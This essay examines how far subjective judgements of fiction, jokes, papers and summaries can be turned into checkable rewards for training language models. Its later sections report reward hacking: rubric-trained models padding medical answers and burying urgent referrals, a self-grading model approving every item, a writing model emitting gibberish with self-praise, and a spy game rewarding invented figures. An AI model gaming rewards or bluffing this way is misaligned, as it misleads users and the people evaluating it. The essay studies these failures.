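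More probes can make a verifier match its instruction more closely, but the instruction may cover less than people want. If a developer asks only for a bug to be fixed, a clumsy patch that fixes it is correct, and a good verifier should accept it. That narrow criterion can pass all three tests, at least when the bug is well defined and the possible inputs are few enough to check. If the developer asked instead for a patch that the maintainers would merge, the maintainers' own verdicts would differ, as they did on the human patches that their projects had already accepted.

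## How much of the judgement of stories, jokes and papers can be checked?

Software tests leave out much of what maintainers care about, but a program can check far less of a short story. Suppose the request is "Write a story of no more than 300 words, told in the first person by a lighthouse keeper, in which the keeper lets the light go out. It should grip the reader."

A program can count the words, so the length limit passes all three tests once somebody has chosen a rule for hyphens.

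The point of view is almost as clear to a reader but harder for a simple program to check. A program that looks for the word "I" will accept a third-person story as first-person if the keeper says "I can't see the rocks." One that ignores quoted speech will still make this mistake if the story includes a page of the keeper's diary. Editors would hardly ever disagree about such cases, and a judge model would probably get nearly all of them right.

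The request also requires the keeper to let the light go out. If a story mentions only that the keeper stayed in bed and that by two o'clock the rocks were dark, a reader would recognise the event but a keyword search would miss it. Readers might disagree about whether a keeper who falls asleep has "let" the light go out, but a more precise request would settle it.

A verifier that checked only the three requirements of length, point of view and event would give the full reward to this twelve-word story: "I keep the lighthouse. Last night I let the light go out."

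It is harder to check whether a story is gripping. One reader may be gripped to the last line while another loses interest in the second sentence, and neither has necessarily missed anything. A developer could name a particular reader, or count how many people finish the story, but either would change the criterion, as naming Maria did for jokes. Researchers can measure how far readers agree and how well a program predicts their choices.

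### Do trained readers agree about fiction?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing from leading American programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. Each reader saw pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author. Readers chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style, without knowing which was by the AI model.

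The table gives the kappas within each group. The "ordinary" models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given instructions and examples. The "fine-tuned" model was a version of ChatGPT trained further on the author's complete works.

| Question | AI model | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Ordinary | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Which is closer in style? | Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.10 |
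| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Which is closer in style? | Fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If readers choose each side of a pair equally often, the trained readers' kappa of 0.41 means that two of them agree on about 70% of pairs, and the general readers' kappa of 0.08 means about 54%. Chance alone would give 50%, so the trained readers shared a good deal of their judgement and the general readers shared almost none.

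The groups also leaned in opposite directions. With the ordinary models, the study's odds ratios imply that trained readers chose the AI excerpt as better written about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. If the general readers had been guessing, their figure would have been close to 50%. Hume might reply that they lacked practice and mistook clichés for polish. But a developer who collects labels still has to decide which group to ask, and that decision determines whether the reward favours the AI excerpts.

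The trained readers may have agreed because they had similar training. They had also written the human excerpts, though nobody judged their own. A shared dislike of the habits of AI prose can't fully explain their agreement, because an AI detector flagged 97% of the ordinary models' excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's, and the readers agreed more about quality in the second set. In that set, they slightly preferred the AI's writing.

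Agreement also depends on what readers compare. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), two readers per book compared a human translation with a machine translation. They preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only 6 of 15 books. On shorter passages they agreed 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both thought one version was significantly better. In *Planning Beyond Text* (2026), five professional screenwriters compared machine-generated narratives and agreed with a kappa of 0.69. These results fit Hume's view that people agree about Milton and Ogilby more readily than about Ovid and Horace.

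### Programs, rubrics and a trained model

Panels like these are small. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, instead collected judgements that people had already made while working or reading. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts, 317 million judgements and 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Some tasks involve predicting a gatekeeper's decision, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others involve predicting which texts experts picked for a prize or a front page, or which ones a crowd voted for. Most of the judgements are totals of votes and online engagement, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

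For each task, the researchers tried to build three predictors.

- **Programs only.** Each program measures something about the text, such as its length or whether its code passes a test. A trained model combines the measurements into a prediction.
- **Programs and rubrics.** A judge model also scores the text on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when someone reads it aloud. Each criterion gets 0, 0.5 or 1.
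- **The full model.** A language model learns directly from the texts and the judgements, so nobody has to put into words what it should look for. It may also receive the scores from the other two predictors.

The improvement from the first predictor to the second is the "verifiability gap", the part of people's preferences that the rubric captures and the programs don't. The improvement from the second to the third is the "articulability gap", the part that a model can learn from examples but that the rubric leaves out.

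Spangher and colleagues measure each predictor by its AUC. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For votes on stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the programs reached 0.609, the programs and rubrics 0.665, and the full model 0.792. To turn these into shares, subtract 0.5 from each and divide by the full model's result:

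- Programs only: 0.109 / 0.292 = 37%
- Programs and rubrics: 0.165 / 0.292 = 57%

The articulability gap is the remaining 43%. These are shares of what the full model could predict, not of everything that made people vote, since the full model put the wrong story first about a fifth of the time.

### Where the gaps are large

In software, mathematics, journalism and law, programs and rubrics captured at least 85% of the predictable preference. In humour, fiction and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. These are field averages based on the 28 tasks that had a usable full model, and individual tasks can differ a lot from their field's average.

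| What the predictors had to predict | Programs only | Programs and rubrics | Full model | Share put into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which programming answer the asker accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| How often other papers cited a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

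The widest gap in software was 28%, for whether a project's maintainers merged a change. That figure is provisional because the team used a different method to train the model for it.

On a question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness were nearly useless for predicting which mathematics answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. This doesn't mean that proofs are a matter of taste, because people also vote for answers that are short, clear or pitched at the right level.

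The result for jokes surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. But two of the strongest criteria were "virality/shareability" and the design of the joke's misdirection and reveal. Asking a judge model how shareable a joke is comes close to asking how many votes it will get. A criterion can name a quality without explaining how to recognise it, and the judge model then relies largely on what it has already learned about jokes. The researchers accept that what can be put into words depends on the reader.

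Experts' picks were generally the easiest to capture with rubrics, and crowd votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.46. Spangher and colleagues connect this to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that people learn by taking part in a group and can't fully state. They don't claim to have shown that the gaps are tacit knowledge.

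Two of the predictors ranked 22 stories about a necromancer, and their rankings give an idea of what the rubrics missed. The top story for the predictor using programs and rubrics was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth. No readers had voted on these stories, so the example doesn't show which choice was better. Among stories that did have votes, when the two predictors chose different top stories for the same prompt, the full model's choice matched the voters' 1.5 times as often as the other predictor's did.

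### Did the researchers miss some criteria?

The articulability gap could exist only because nobody had looked hard enough for criteria. To test this, Spangher and colleagues had language models propose new criteria over many rounds. For story votes, the AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and seemed to be levelling off at 0.668. Better prompts and stronger judge models helped only a little.

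They also estimated what the undiscovered criteria would add, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals they haven't seen. If most of the animals in today's traps are new to the researchers, many more must be out there. Here, let G be the improvement from the last round of proposals and μ the share of those proposals that were new. The undiscovered criteria should then add at most about

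G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round raised the AUC by 0.010 and 40% of its proposals were new, the limit is 0.010 × 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.007. The formula assumes that, with rare exceptions, criteria found later are worth no more than those found earlier.

A comparison in the paper's appendix suggests that this estimate was too low. When the researchers added criteria from other automatic discovery methods, the AUC for story votes rose to 0.703, well above the estimated plateau. The added criteria improved prediction by more than the estimated limit on ten of the thirteen tasks the researchers could compare. With these criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones, the average gap on those tasks fell from 38% to 21%. For story votes, the share put into words rose from 57% to about 73%.

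A gap remained on twelve of the thirteen tasks, though it was tiny on one. But the headline figures probably understate how much people could put into words, especially since no expert wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor might well name something the automatic search missed.

### Did the full model learn the wrong things?

The full model's score could instead be too high, because the model may have learned cues that predict votes but have nothing to do with quality, such as traces of when somebody posted a joke.

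Spangher and colleagues looked for such cues by scrambling the words of each text and scoring it again. If a measure of "pacing" still separates popular stories from unpopular ones after scrambling, it must depend on something other than pacing, such as length or vocabulary. They also checked whether each measure still worked among texts of the same length, period or topic, and asked a language model whether the measure concerned the quality of the work or how the data came about. They tested the procedure by adding a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and it detected the mark.

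They then deleted the cues from the texts, compared texts with the same cues, or subtracted the cues' effect from the predictions. For story votes, subtracting the effect of 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the 0.665 from programs and rubrics. But the full model kept its lead on only 3 of the 13 tasks where they tried this subtraction. For acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, its AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the rubrics' 0.668.

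Subtraction can remove too much. If longer stories tend to be better, taking out the effect of length also takes out some quality. Spangher and colleagues therefore regard the other ten results as uninformative. That is fair, but it leaves good evidence of a gap for story votes and citations, and much weaker evidence for conference acceptance. Even for stories, the most generous estimate for the rubrics is 0.712, only 0.023 below a stricter estimate of 0.735 for the full model, which also subtracts more complicated effects of the cues.

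### Seventeen executable checks

Most of the programs don't verify anything, despite the name "verifiability gap". After two reviewers pointed out that being checkable by code isn't the same as being verifiable, Spangher and colleagues went through all 940 of their program-based measures. Only 17 were executable checks, which establish a definite fact about a text, such as whether code passes its tests. All 17 belonged to the task about merging software changes. Of the rest, 918 were surface statistics, such as length, structure and readability, and five were metadata or scores from trained models.

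One of the strongest programs for stories was supposed to measure the shape of the plot. It used the paragraph structure and the rise in verb density through the text. Both may accompany rising action when people are trying to tell a good story, but a model trained to satisfy the program could produce both with nonsense.

Spangher and colleagues later built executable checks for other fields where they could. In fiction, these checks applied to 0.4% of the stories and predicted votes no better than chance. So the 37% for story votes is the share that surface statistics can predict, and a program can verify hardly any of it. They recommend reading their figures this way for every field except software.

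### Do votes measure quality?

All three predictors are only as informative as the judgements they predict. "Which of two stories got more votes?" has a single correct answer that a program can look up, but votes also depend on when a story appeared and how well known its author was.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, tried to remove some of these influences. They paired stories from r/WritingPrompts only when the more popular one had appeared later and so had had less time to collect votes, and they balanced the pairs for length. A model trained on 43,827 pairs then picked the more popular story in 78% of new pairs. The best judge model without this training did so in 73%.

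They also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used the trained model to pick the best and worst of each set. When 46 people compared the best story with the worst, they chose the one the model had ranked best only 56.4% of the time. On five other collections of writing judgements, mostly about edited or AI-written text, the model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%.

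The 56.4% is lower than the 78% partly because individual readers are hard to predict. If two readers agree on only 54% of pairs, as Chakrabarty's general readers roughly did, then a typical reader sides with the majority about 64% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice couldn't beat that. The model's 56.4% is lower still, so it had probably learned some things about Reddit that don't carry over to other readers.

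Prizes and acceptances are also distorted measures of quality. In the data from Spangher and colleagues, the criteria that predicted a paper's citations overlapped only partly with those that predicted its prizes. Some decisions also depend on things outside the text. When the researchers tried to predict which sketches the television show *Saturday Night Live* would cut after dress rehearsal, programs and rubrics did no better than chance. The small sample of 72 scripts may partly explain this, but the actors' performances and the show's running time surely mattered too.

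### Two committees for the same papers

Academic conferences offer a better test of expert agreement, because their organisers can have two independent committees judge the same papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did this with about a tenth of its submissions in both 2014 and 2021. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 experiment.

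| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share with conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

If the committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of submissions. The real committees disagreed less, but mainly because they agreed on what to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, almost the same share as in 2014. Agreement was lowest on the top papers. In 2021 the two sets of committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists.

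Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the 203 papers with conflicting decisions and received comments on 99 of them. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer thought the paper was borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some conflicts came from error, as when one committee noticed a faulty proof or an earlier paper that the other had missed. In others, the committees valued the same contribution differently. AI safety researchers disagreed about research proposals for a similar mix of reasons.

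Cortes and Lawrence modelled each of the 2014 scores as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. They estimated the variances of these parts at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after correcting for strictness was specific to the individual reviewer. They call this half subjective, but it also includes ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking an error in a proof.

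Reviewers as a group still know much more than the predictors could extract from a paper. For ICLR, Spangher and colleagues found that the average recommendation from a random half of a paper's reviewers predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. The comparison favours the reviewers because their recommendations helped to determine the decision. Still, rubrics captured 61% of what one fairly small language model could learn about ICLR acceptance, so they probably captured a smaller share of what reviewers could recognise.

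None of this shows whether the committees chose the right papers. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no detectable relation between an accepted paper's review score and its later citations. Among rejected papers they found a weak correlation of 0.22, and they conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. That may be right, but accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relation harder to detect, and citations measure attention as well as merit. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

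## Can a task that fails be rewritten so that it passes?

A developer who wants better stories or better medical advice can train the model on a related task whose results can be checked, and hope that the improvement carries over, even if experts don't agree on what is good. Researchers have tried this with checklists, multiple-choice questions, contests between outputs, and a party game in which one player lacks information. Several describe the resulting rewards as verifiable. That may be true of the new task, but the new task may not require the same thing as the original.

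Suppose a town council publishes a 40-page report that recommends closing its swimming pool on 1 June because repairs would cost £3 million. The report also mentions that 412 residents answered a survey and that the council looked at two other sites. A resident asks a model to "write a helpful summary of this report". A parent whose children swim there and a councillor worried about the budget could prefer different summaries without either being wrong, so there is no single correct verdict for a program to compute.

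### Rubrics graded item by item

In a framework called Rubrics as Rewards, which Gunjal and colleagues introduced in 2025, a judge model grades each output against a written checklist:

1. An expert or a language model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each one a weight.
2. The judge model decides whether each sampled output meets each criterion.
3. Each output's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria.

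A rubric for the pool report might have five equally weighted criteria: whether the summary gives the recommendation, the cost, the closing date, the number of survey responses and the other sites. Each criterion passes, or very nearly passes, the three tests. The question of whether the summary gives the closing date, for example, has one correct answer, experts would agree on it, and a judge model will rarely get it wrong.

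The total, however, can rank a worse summary above a better one. A short summary with the recommendation, the cost and the date scores 3/5 = 0.6. A longer one that covers everything except the recommendation scores 0.8, though its reader won't learn that the council may close the pool. The rubric gives the survey, which the resident never asked about, the same weight as the recommendation.

With partial credit, a longer checklist gives a steadier reward if the judge model's errors on the criteria are independent. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the judge's average verdict over K criteria is then at most 1/(4K). But partial credit also rewards incomplete outputs. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an output that meets two of the three requirements earns 2/3 despite failing the task. Adding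 criteria doesn't remove this bias.

Dash and colleagues tested the method on IFEval. They trained a model on a judge model's checklist verdicts and used the benchmark's own programs only to measure the result. Accuracy rose by up to 11.1 percentage points, so a model can learn to meet a checkable criterion from checklist verdicts even when the judge is imperfect.

### Removing the judge's noise

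A rubric criterion such as "suitable tone" is much harder to grade than a closing date, and the judge model may pass a summary on one reading and fail it on the next. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such criteria and drop them from the reward.

Their method has the judge grade every output several times on each criterion. Let q be the chance that the judge passes a particular output. The variance of a single verdict then splits into real differences between outputs and the judge's own inconsistency:

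Var(verdict) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q)

Averaging K verdicts divides the second part of the variance by K. A criterion's reliability is the share of the remaining variance that comes from real differences. The table gives three invented criteria for the pool summaries, with five verdicts on each summary.

| Criterion | Chance of passing, for each half of the summaries | Real differences | Noise after averaging | Reliability |
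|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the closing date | 100% and 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the costs clearly | 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.032 | 0.74 |
| Has a suitable tone | 60% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.048 | 0.17 |

With only one verdict per summary, all three criteria would look the same, since the judge would pass about half the summaries on each, but repeated verdicts show the difference. In practice the true chances are unknown, so the method estimates the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half. If that probability is too low, the criterion doesn't count towards the reward for that prompt.

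Yin and colleagues compared this with ordinary rubric rewards that averaged the same number of verdicts but kept every criterion. On five test sets of medical and professional questions, a small model's average score rose from 30.62 to 33.71 and a larger model's from 43.85 to 47.51. On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, more than 40% of the signals during training had been unstable.

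Making the judge choose its most probable output every time made its verdicts more consistent, but its agreement with human experts fell by more than 15%. Filtering the verdicts worked better. In samples that three experts checked, the verdicts that remained agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time.

That figure measures whether outputs met the criteria, not whether meeting them makes an answer good. The filter can also change what the rubric measures. If residents care about tone but the judge can't assess it reliably, the reward won't reflect tone unless the developer protects that criterion, which the method allows.

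### Choosing the better of two answers

Rewriting a task as a multiple-choice question removes the need to grade the model's writing. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses about 20,000 prompts from existing preference datasets, each with two answers and a label for the preferred one. The training software puts the answers in random order, the model reasons about them and picks A or B, and a program compares the letter with the label.

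For the pool report, the model would read two summaries and choose one. The only correct answer is the summary labelled as better, and a program can check the model's choice against that label. But the label may record only one annotator's preference, and the councillor might have chosen the other summary. The new task also rewards the model for recognising a good summary, while the resident wanted it to write one.

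Some skill evidently carried over to seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction-following. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged 32.66 on them before training, 37.47 after training against a reward model and 40.76 after training with the multiple-choice method. The difference was smaller when both methods used the same prompts, with 35.60 for multiple choice and 33.85 for the reward model. A standard method that learns directly from the preferred and rejected answers reached only 33.77, so the labels alone don't explain the gain.

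However, a model trained only on the multiple-choice questions began to give very short responses, presumably because it only needed to produce a letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training against a reward model. Only the reward model scored the trained model's own writing, so the experiment doesn't show that a purely verifiable reward can improve that writing. A model can be much better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, as with the small model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly but couldn't produce one.

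### Contests between outputs

A judge model can instead compare the model's own outputs. In Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Writing-Zero*, the judge is a language model that writes out principles for the comparison, criticises both texts and gives each a score. The researchers trained it to score the preferred text higher in pairs with known human preferences. To train the writing model, they then repeated these steps:

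1. The model writes a group of 16 responses to a prompt.
2. The software picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares every response with the reference.
4. A response that beats the reference earns +1, and any other earns −1.
5. If the results are too lopsided, such as 13 wins and 3 losses, the software discards the prompt.

The table compares this with training against a reward model that gives each text a single score. The team's own test uses a separate scoring model that closely matched human judgements.

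| Model | Team's own writing test | WritingBench, a public benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Trained on single scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained on comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The model that scored highest on WritingBench had begun to write largely unreadable gibberish, as Jia and colleagues noticed during training. It had also learned to add long explanations of how well its text met the request.

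The judge that made the comparisons picked the preferred text in only 57.5% of creative-writing pairs, against 64.7% for the single-score model. Yet training on the judge's comparisons worked better, so a reward's accuracy on a fixed set of texts does not reliably predict how well it will work once a model trains against it.

People judged a second model, which had learned from examples of good writing before the comparisons began. On 166 prompts, they preferred it to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. They preferred it to a version trained on single scores 28 times and preferred that version 18 times, with 120 ties, a difference that could easily be luck.

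*Tournament Style RL* uses references that stay the same throughout training. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of answers of varying quality and rank them. Each new output is compared with every reference, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A pool summary that beat six of eight references would earn 0.75. This method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs without knowing their source also judged its outputs better.

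With fixed references, a score means the same thing from week to week, but a strong model might eventually beat all eight every time. Every reward in the group would then be 1, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. Jia and colleagues chose changing references partly because old ones soon become too weak. But with a changing reference, an output can win by being less bad than its neighbour. *ArenaRL* (2026), which ranks a whole group of outputs, gives the best of five a reward of 1 and the others 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and would do so even if all five summaries gave the wrong closing date.

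Comparisons can make judging easier, but they don't create a correct verdict. The parent and the councillor can still disagree about which of two summaries is more helpful. A program can compute only which one the judge model prefers, which is a different criterion from helpfulness. If the judge favours long or confident summaries, the reward will too.

### Hiding part of the report

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, avoid an outside judge by adding a secret to the task. They based their method, SpyRL, on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* For the pool report, one round would go like this:

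1. Five players, all controlled by the model in training, receive the report. One of them, the spy, gets a copy with a continuous 20% of the text blanked out.
2. Each player writes a summary.
3. The players read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is.
4. A player who identifies the spy earns a reward of 1 for voting, and any other player earns 0.
5. Each player also earns a reward for writing, which falls as the votes against that player rise.

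The software chose the spy, so it can check every vote exactly. Experts who read the summaries might disagree about who had the incomplete report, but the correct answer is on record. The question passes the tests of single ground truth and computability even if it fails the test of expert agreement.

The reward for writing is less secure. Let m be the number of votes against a player and m̄ the average for the four players with the full report. In the simplest version, the spy earns −(m_spy − m̄), and each of the others earns

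(m_spy − m̄)/4 − (m − m̄)

If the spy gets three votes and one of the others gets two, then m̄ = 0.5. The spy earns −2.5, the wrongly suspected player earns −0.875 and the remaining three earn 1.125 each. The suspected player had the full report and may have written an excellent summary, but the other players thought it looked incomplete. Although Wang and colleagues present the method as creating verifiable rewards, they label the rewards for writing "non-verifiable" in a comment in their algorithm. These rewards depend on the judgement of the voters, which are copies of the model. When the researchers froze the voters during mathematics training, accuracy on one test stalled at about 72%, compared with 79.5% when writers and voters improved together.

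The game improved the summaries on Wang and colleagues' measures. On a set of government reports, a small model's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 30.2 to 36.7, compared with 33.2 for a rival self-training method. In 74.6% of comparisons, GPT-4o rated the SpyRL summary above the untrained model's. For creative writing, ten PhD students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts, and on one of the two benchmarks they placed the SpyRL story above the untrained model's for 80% of prompts. GPT-4o rated the SpyRL stories about as good as those from a model trained with GPT-4o as a rubric judge.

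The game also rewards behaviour that the resident didn't ask for. A helpful summary might leave out the section on other sites, but a player who leaves it out may look like a spy whose copy lacked it, so players have a reason to include details from every part of the report. The spy also has a reason to bluff. If the missing pages contain the cost, inventing a plausible figure may attract fewer votes than admitting the gap, and one invented number would hardly change the ROUGE-L score. Wang and colleagues write that training should encourage outputs that are "both higher-quality and more deceptive". That is fine in a party game, but it is worrying in a model that summarises reports.

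### Has the criterion become checkable?

One way to find out is to look for an output on which the new check and the person who set the task give different verdicts, and then ask that person which verdict should change. The resident might say, "All I wanted was the recommendation, the cost and the date." Then a three-item rubric states the criterion, which the word "helpful" described only vaguely. But suppose a summary gives all three facts and wrongly adds that the pool will reopen in the autumn. If the resident rejects it, the rubric is a proxy, because the summary gets full marks but fails the request.

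| Question that the check answers | Single ground truth | Expert agreement | Computable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this summary helpful? (the original) | No | Not reliably | No |
| Does it give the closing date? | Yes | Yes | Very nearly |
| Did the model pick the labelled summary? | Yes | Yes, given the label | Yes, given the label |
| Does this judge model prefer it to the reference? | Yes | Yes, given the judge's verdict | Yes |
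| Did this player identify the spy? | Yes | Yes, given the record | Yes, given the record |

The new questions pass easily, but only the one about the closing date covers part of what makes the summary helpful. The other three are about a label, a judge and a secret that the software made up. Of these methods, only rubrics can make some of the original criterion checkable, and their weighted total is still a proxy unless the resident would accept every trade-off it allows.

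### The case for a good proxy

Defenders of these methods can reply that training has always relied on proxies. Wang and colleagues point to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from a made-up task such as filling in missing words. Hardly anyone needs the missing words, but a model has to learn a great deal about language to supply them. On this view, a proxy only has to exercise the same abilities as the real task. Their results offer some support, since models trained on summaries also improved at stories and vice versa, whereas training on mathematics made the model worse at both.

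The analogy works best for the vote on the spy, because the answer, like a missing word, is fixed before anyone plays. It works less well for the writing reward or a rubric, since a model can raise its score on those by finding whatever impresses the judge. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore examines what evidence makes a reward trustworthy once a model is optimising it.

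Another defence of rubrics is that they may record something experts agree on. Practising clinicians wrote HealthBench's consensus criteria, which include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Doctors who would score a whole answer differently can still agree on that. Models can also apply such criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with medical and science experts, and found that their agreement was within the range that experts reach with one another.

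However, agreement on each criterion doesn't settle how to weight them. A clinician may accept every item on a list and still object to an answer that meets nine minor items but misses the emergency.

### What models learn to exploit

Training can exploit flaws in both the judge and the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by training models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

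With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for something the answer only implied. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, so a better judge solves much of this problem.

A strong judge doesn't repair an incomplete rubric. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went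 to accuracy or to things an answer should avoid. The rubrics left out qualities that mattered, just as the written criteria for stories missed part of what readers liked.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off within the rubric. As the total score rose, the scores for some groups of criteria steadily fell.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trained a small model on medical rubrics, provides the clearest measured case. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's checklists for individual cases, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the clinicians' consensus criteria, which the training never used. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, including one that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

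Clinicians set that standard, but a model applied it, so people did not directly rate the answers as worse. Two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all.

An experiment helps explain the fall. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. An answer could therefore score higher by dropping the key advice and naming one more item, just as the pool summary scored higher by leaving out the recommendation.

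Cutting the answers by 42% didn't restore the lost quality, so length alone wasn't the cause. Changing how the criteria combine did help. The researchers sorted them into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. For the pool report, the recommendation, cost and date could form a group worth 3/5, and the survey and other sites a group worth 2/5. The short summary would still earn 0.6, but the one without the recommendation would drop from 0.8 to 0.4.

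Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With these changes, the medical model scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria and 35.0 on the case checklists. Both scores are higher than with ordinary rubric training, but the consensus score is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The damage varied by subject. Both rubric-free judges preferred the model trained with ordinary rubrics in dialogue and creative writing, but they disagreed in science. This may be why the comparisons by human readers look more encouraging than the medical results. Those readers mostly judged writing, where an extra detail rarely does much harm, whereas someone reading a long medical answer can miss the one important sentence.

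Developers can look for exploitation of the training reward by using evidence from outside it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading new outputs every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model being trained is learning to exploit the training judge.

Outside evidence is most needed when a model grades itself. In one experiment, Dash and colleagues had a single model write the responses and mark the checklists, and trained both abilities together. The model learned to answer "yes" to almost every item, so its measured reward improved while its accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. They reduced the problem by adding training on correctly labelled examples and a penalty for approving everything. The fall was easy to see because IFEval uses programs to check responses. No such program exists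 for checking whether a summary is helpful, so a developer would need to ask residents to read some.

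## Does failing the tests keep AI from improving at a task?

Many of the methods for rewriting a task made models better by some measure, even where nobody could check the original criterion. Failing the tests therefore doesn't stop AI from improving at a task, but it might slow or limit the improvement.

Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. When checks are quick and reliable, a network can learn more, because training can take many steps, each with plenty of information about what worked. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, because a program can measure any proposed arrangement. Wei expects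 a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

The law allows for progress on hard-to-verify tasks but predicts that it will be slower. Most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them. But people who build benchmarks avoid tasks they can't grade, so Wei's evidence includes few hard-to-verify benchmarks and shows little about how AI does on such tasks.

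### A delay or a lower limit?

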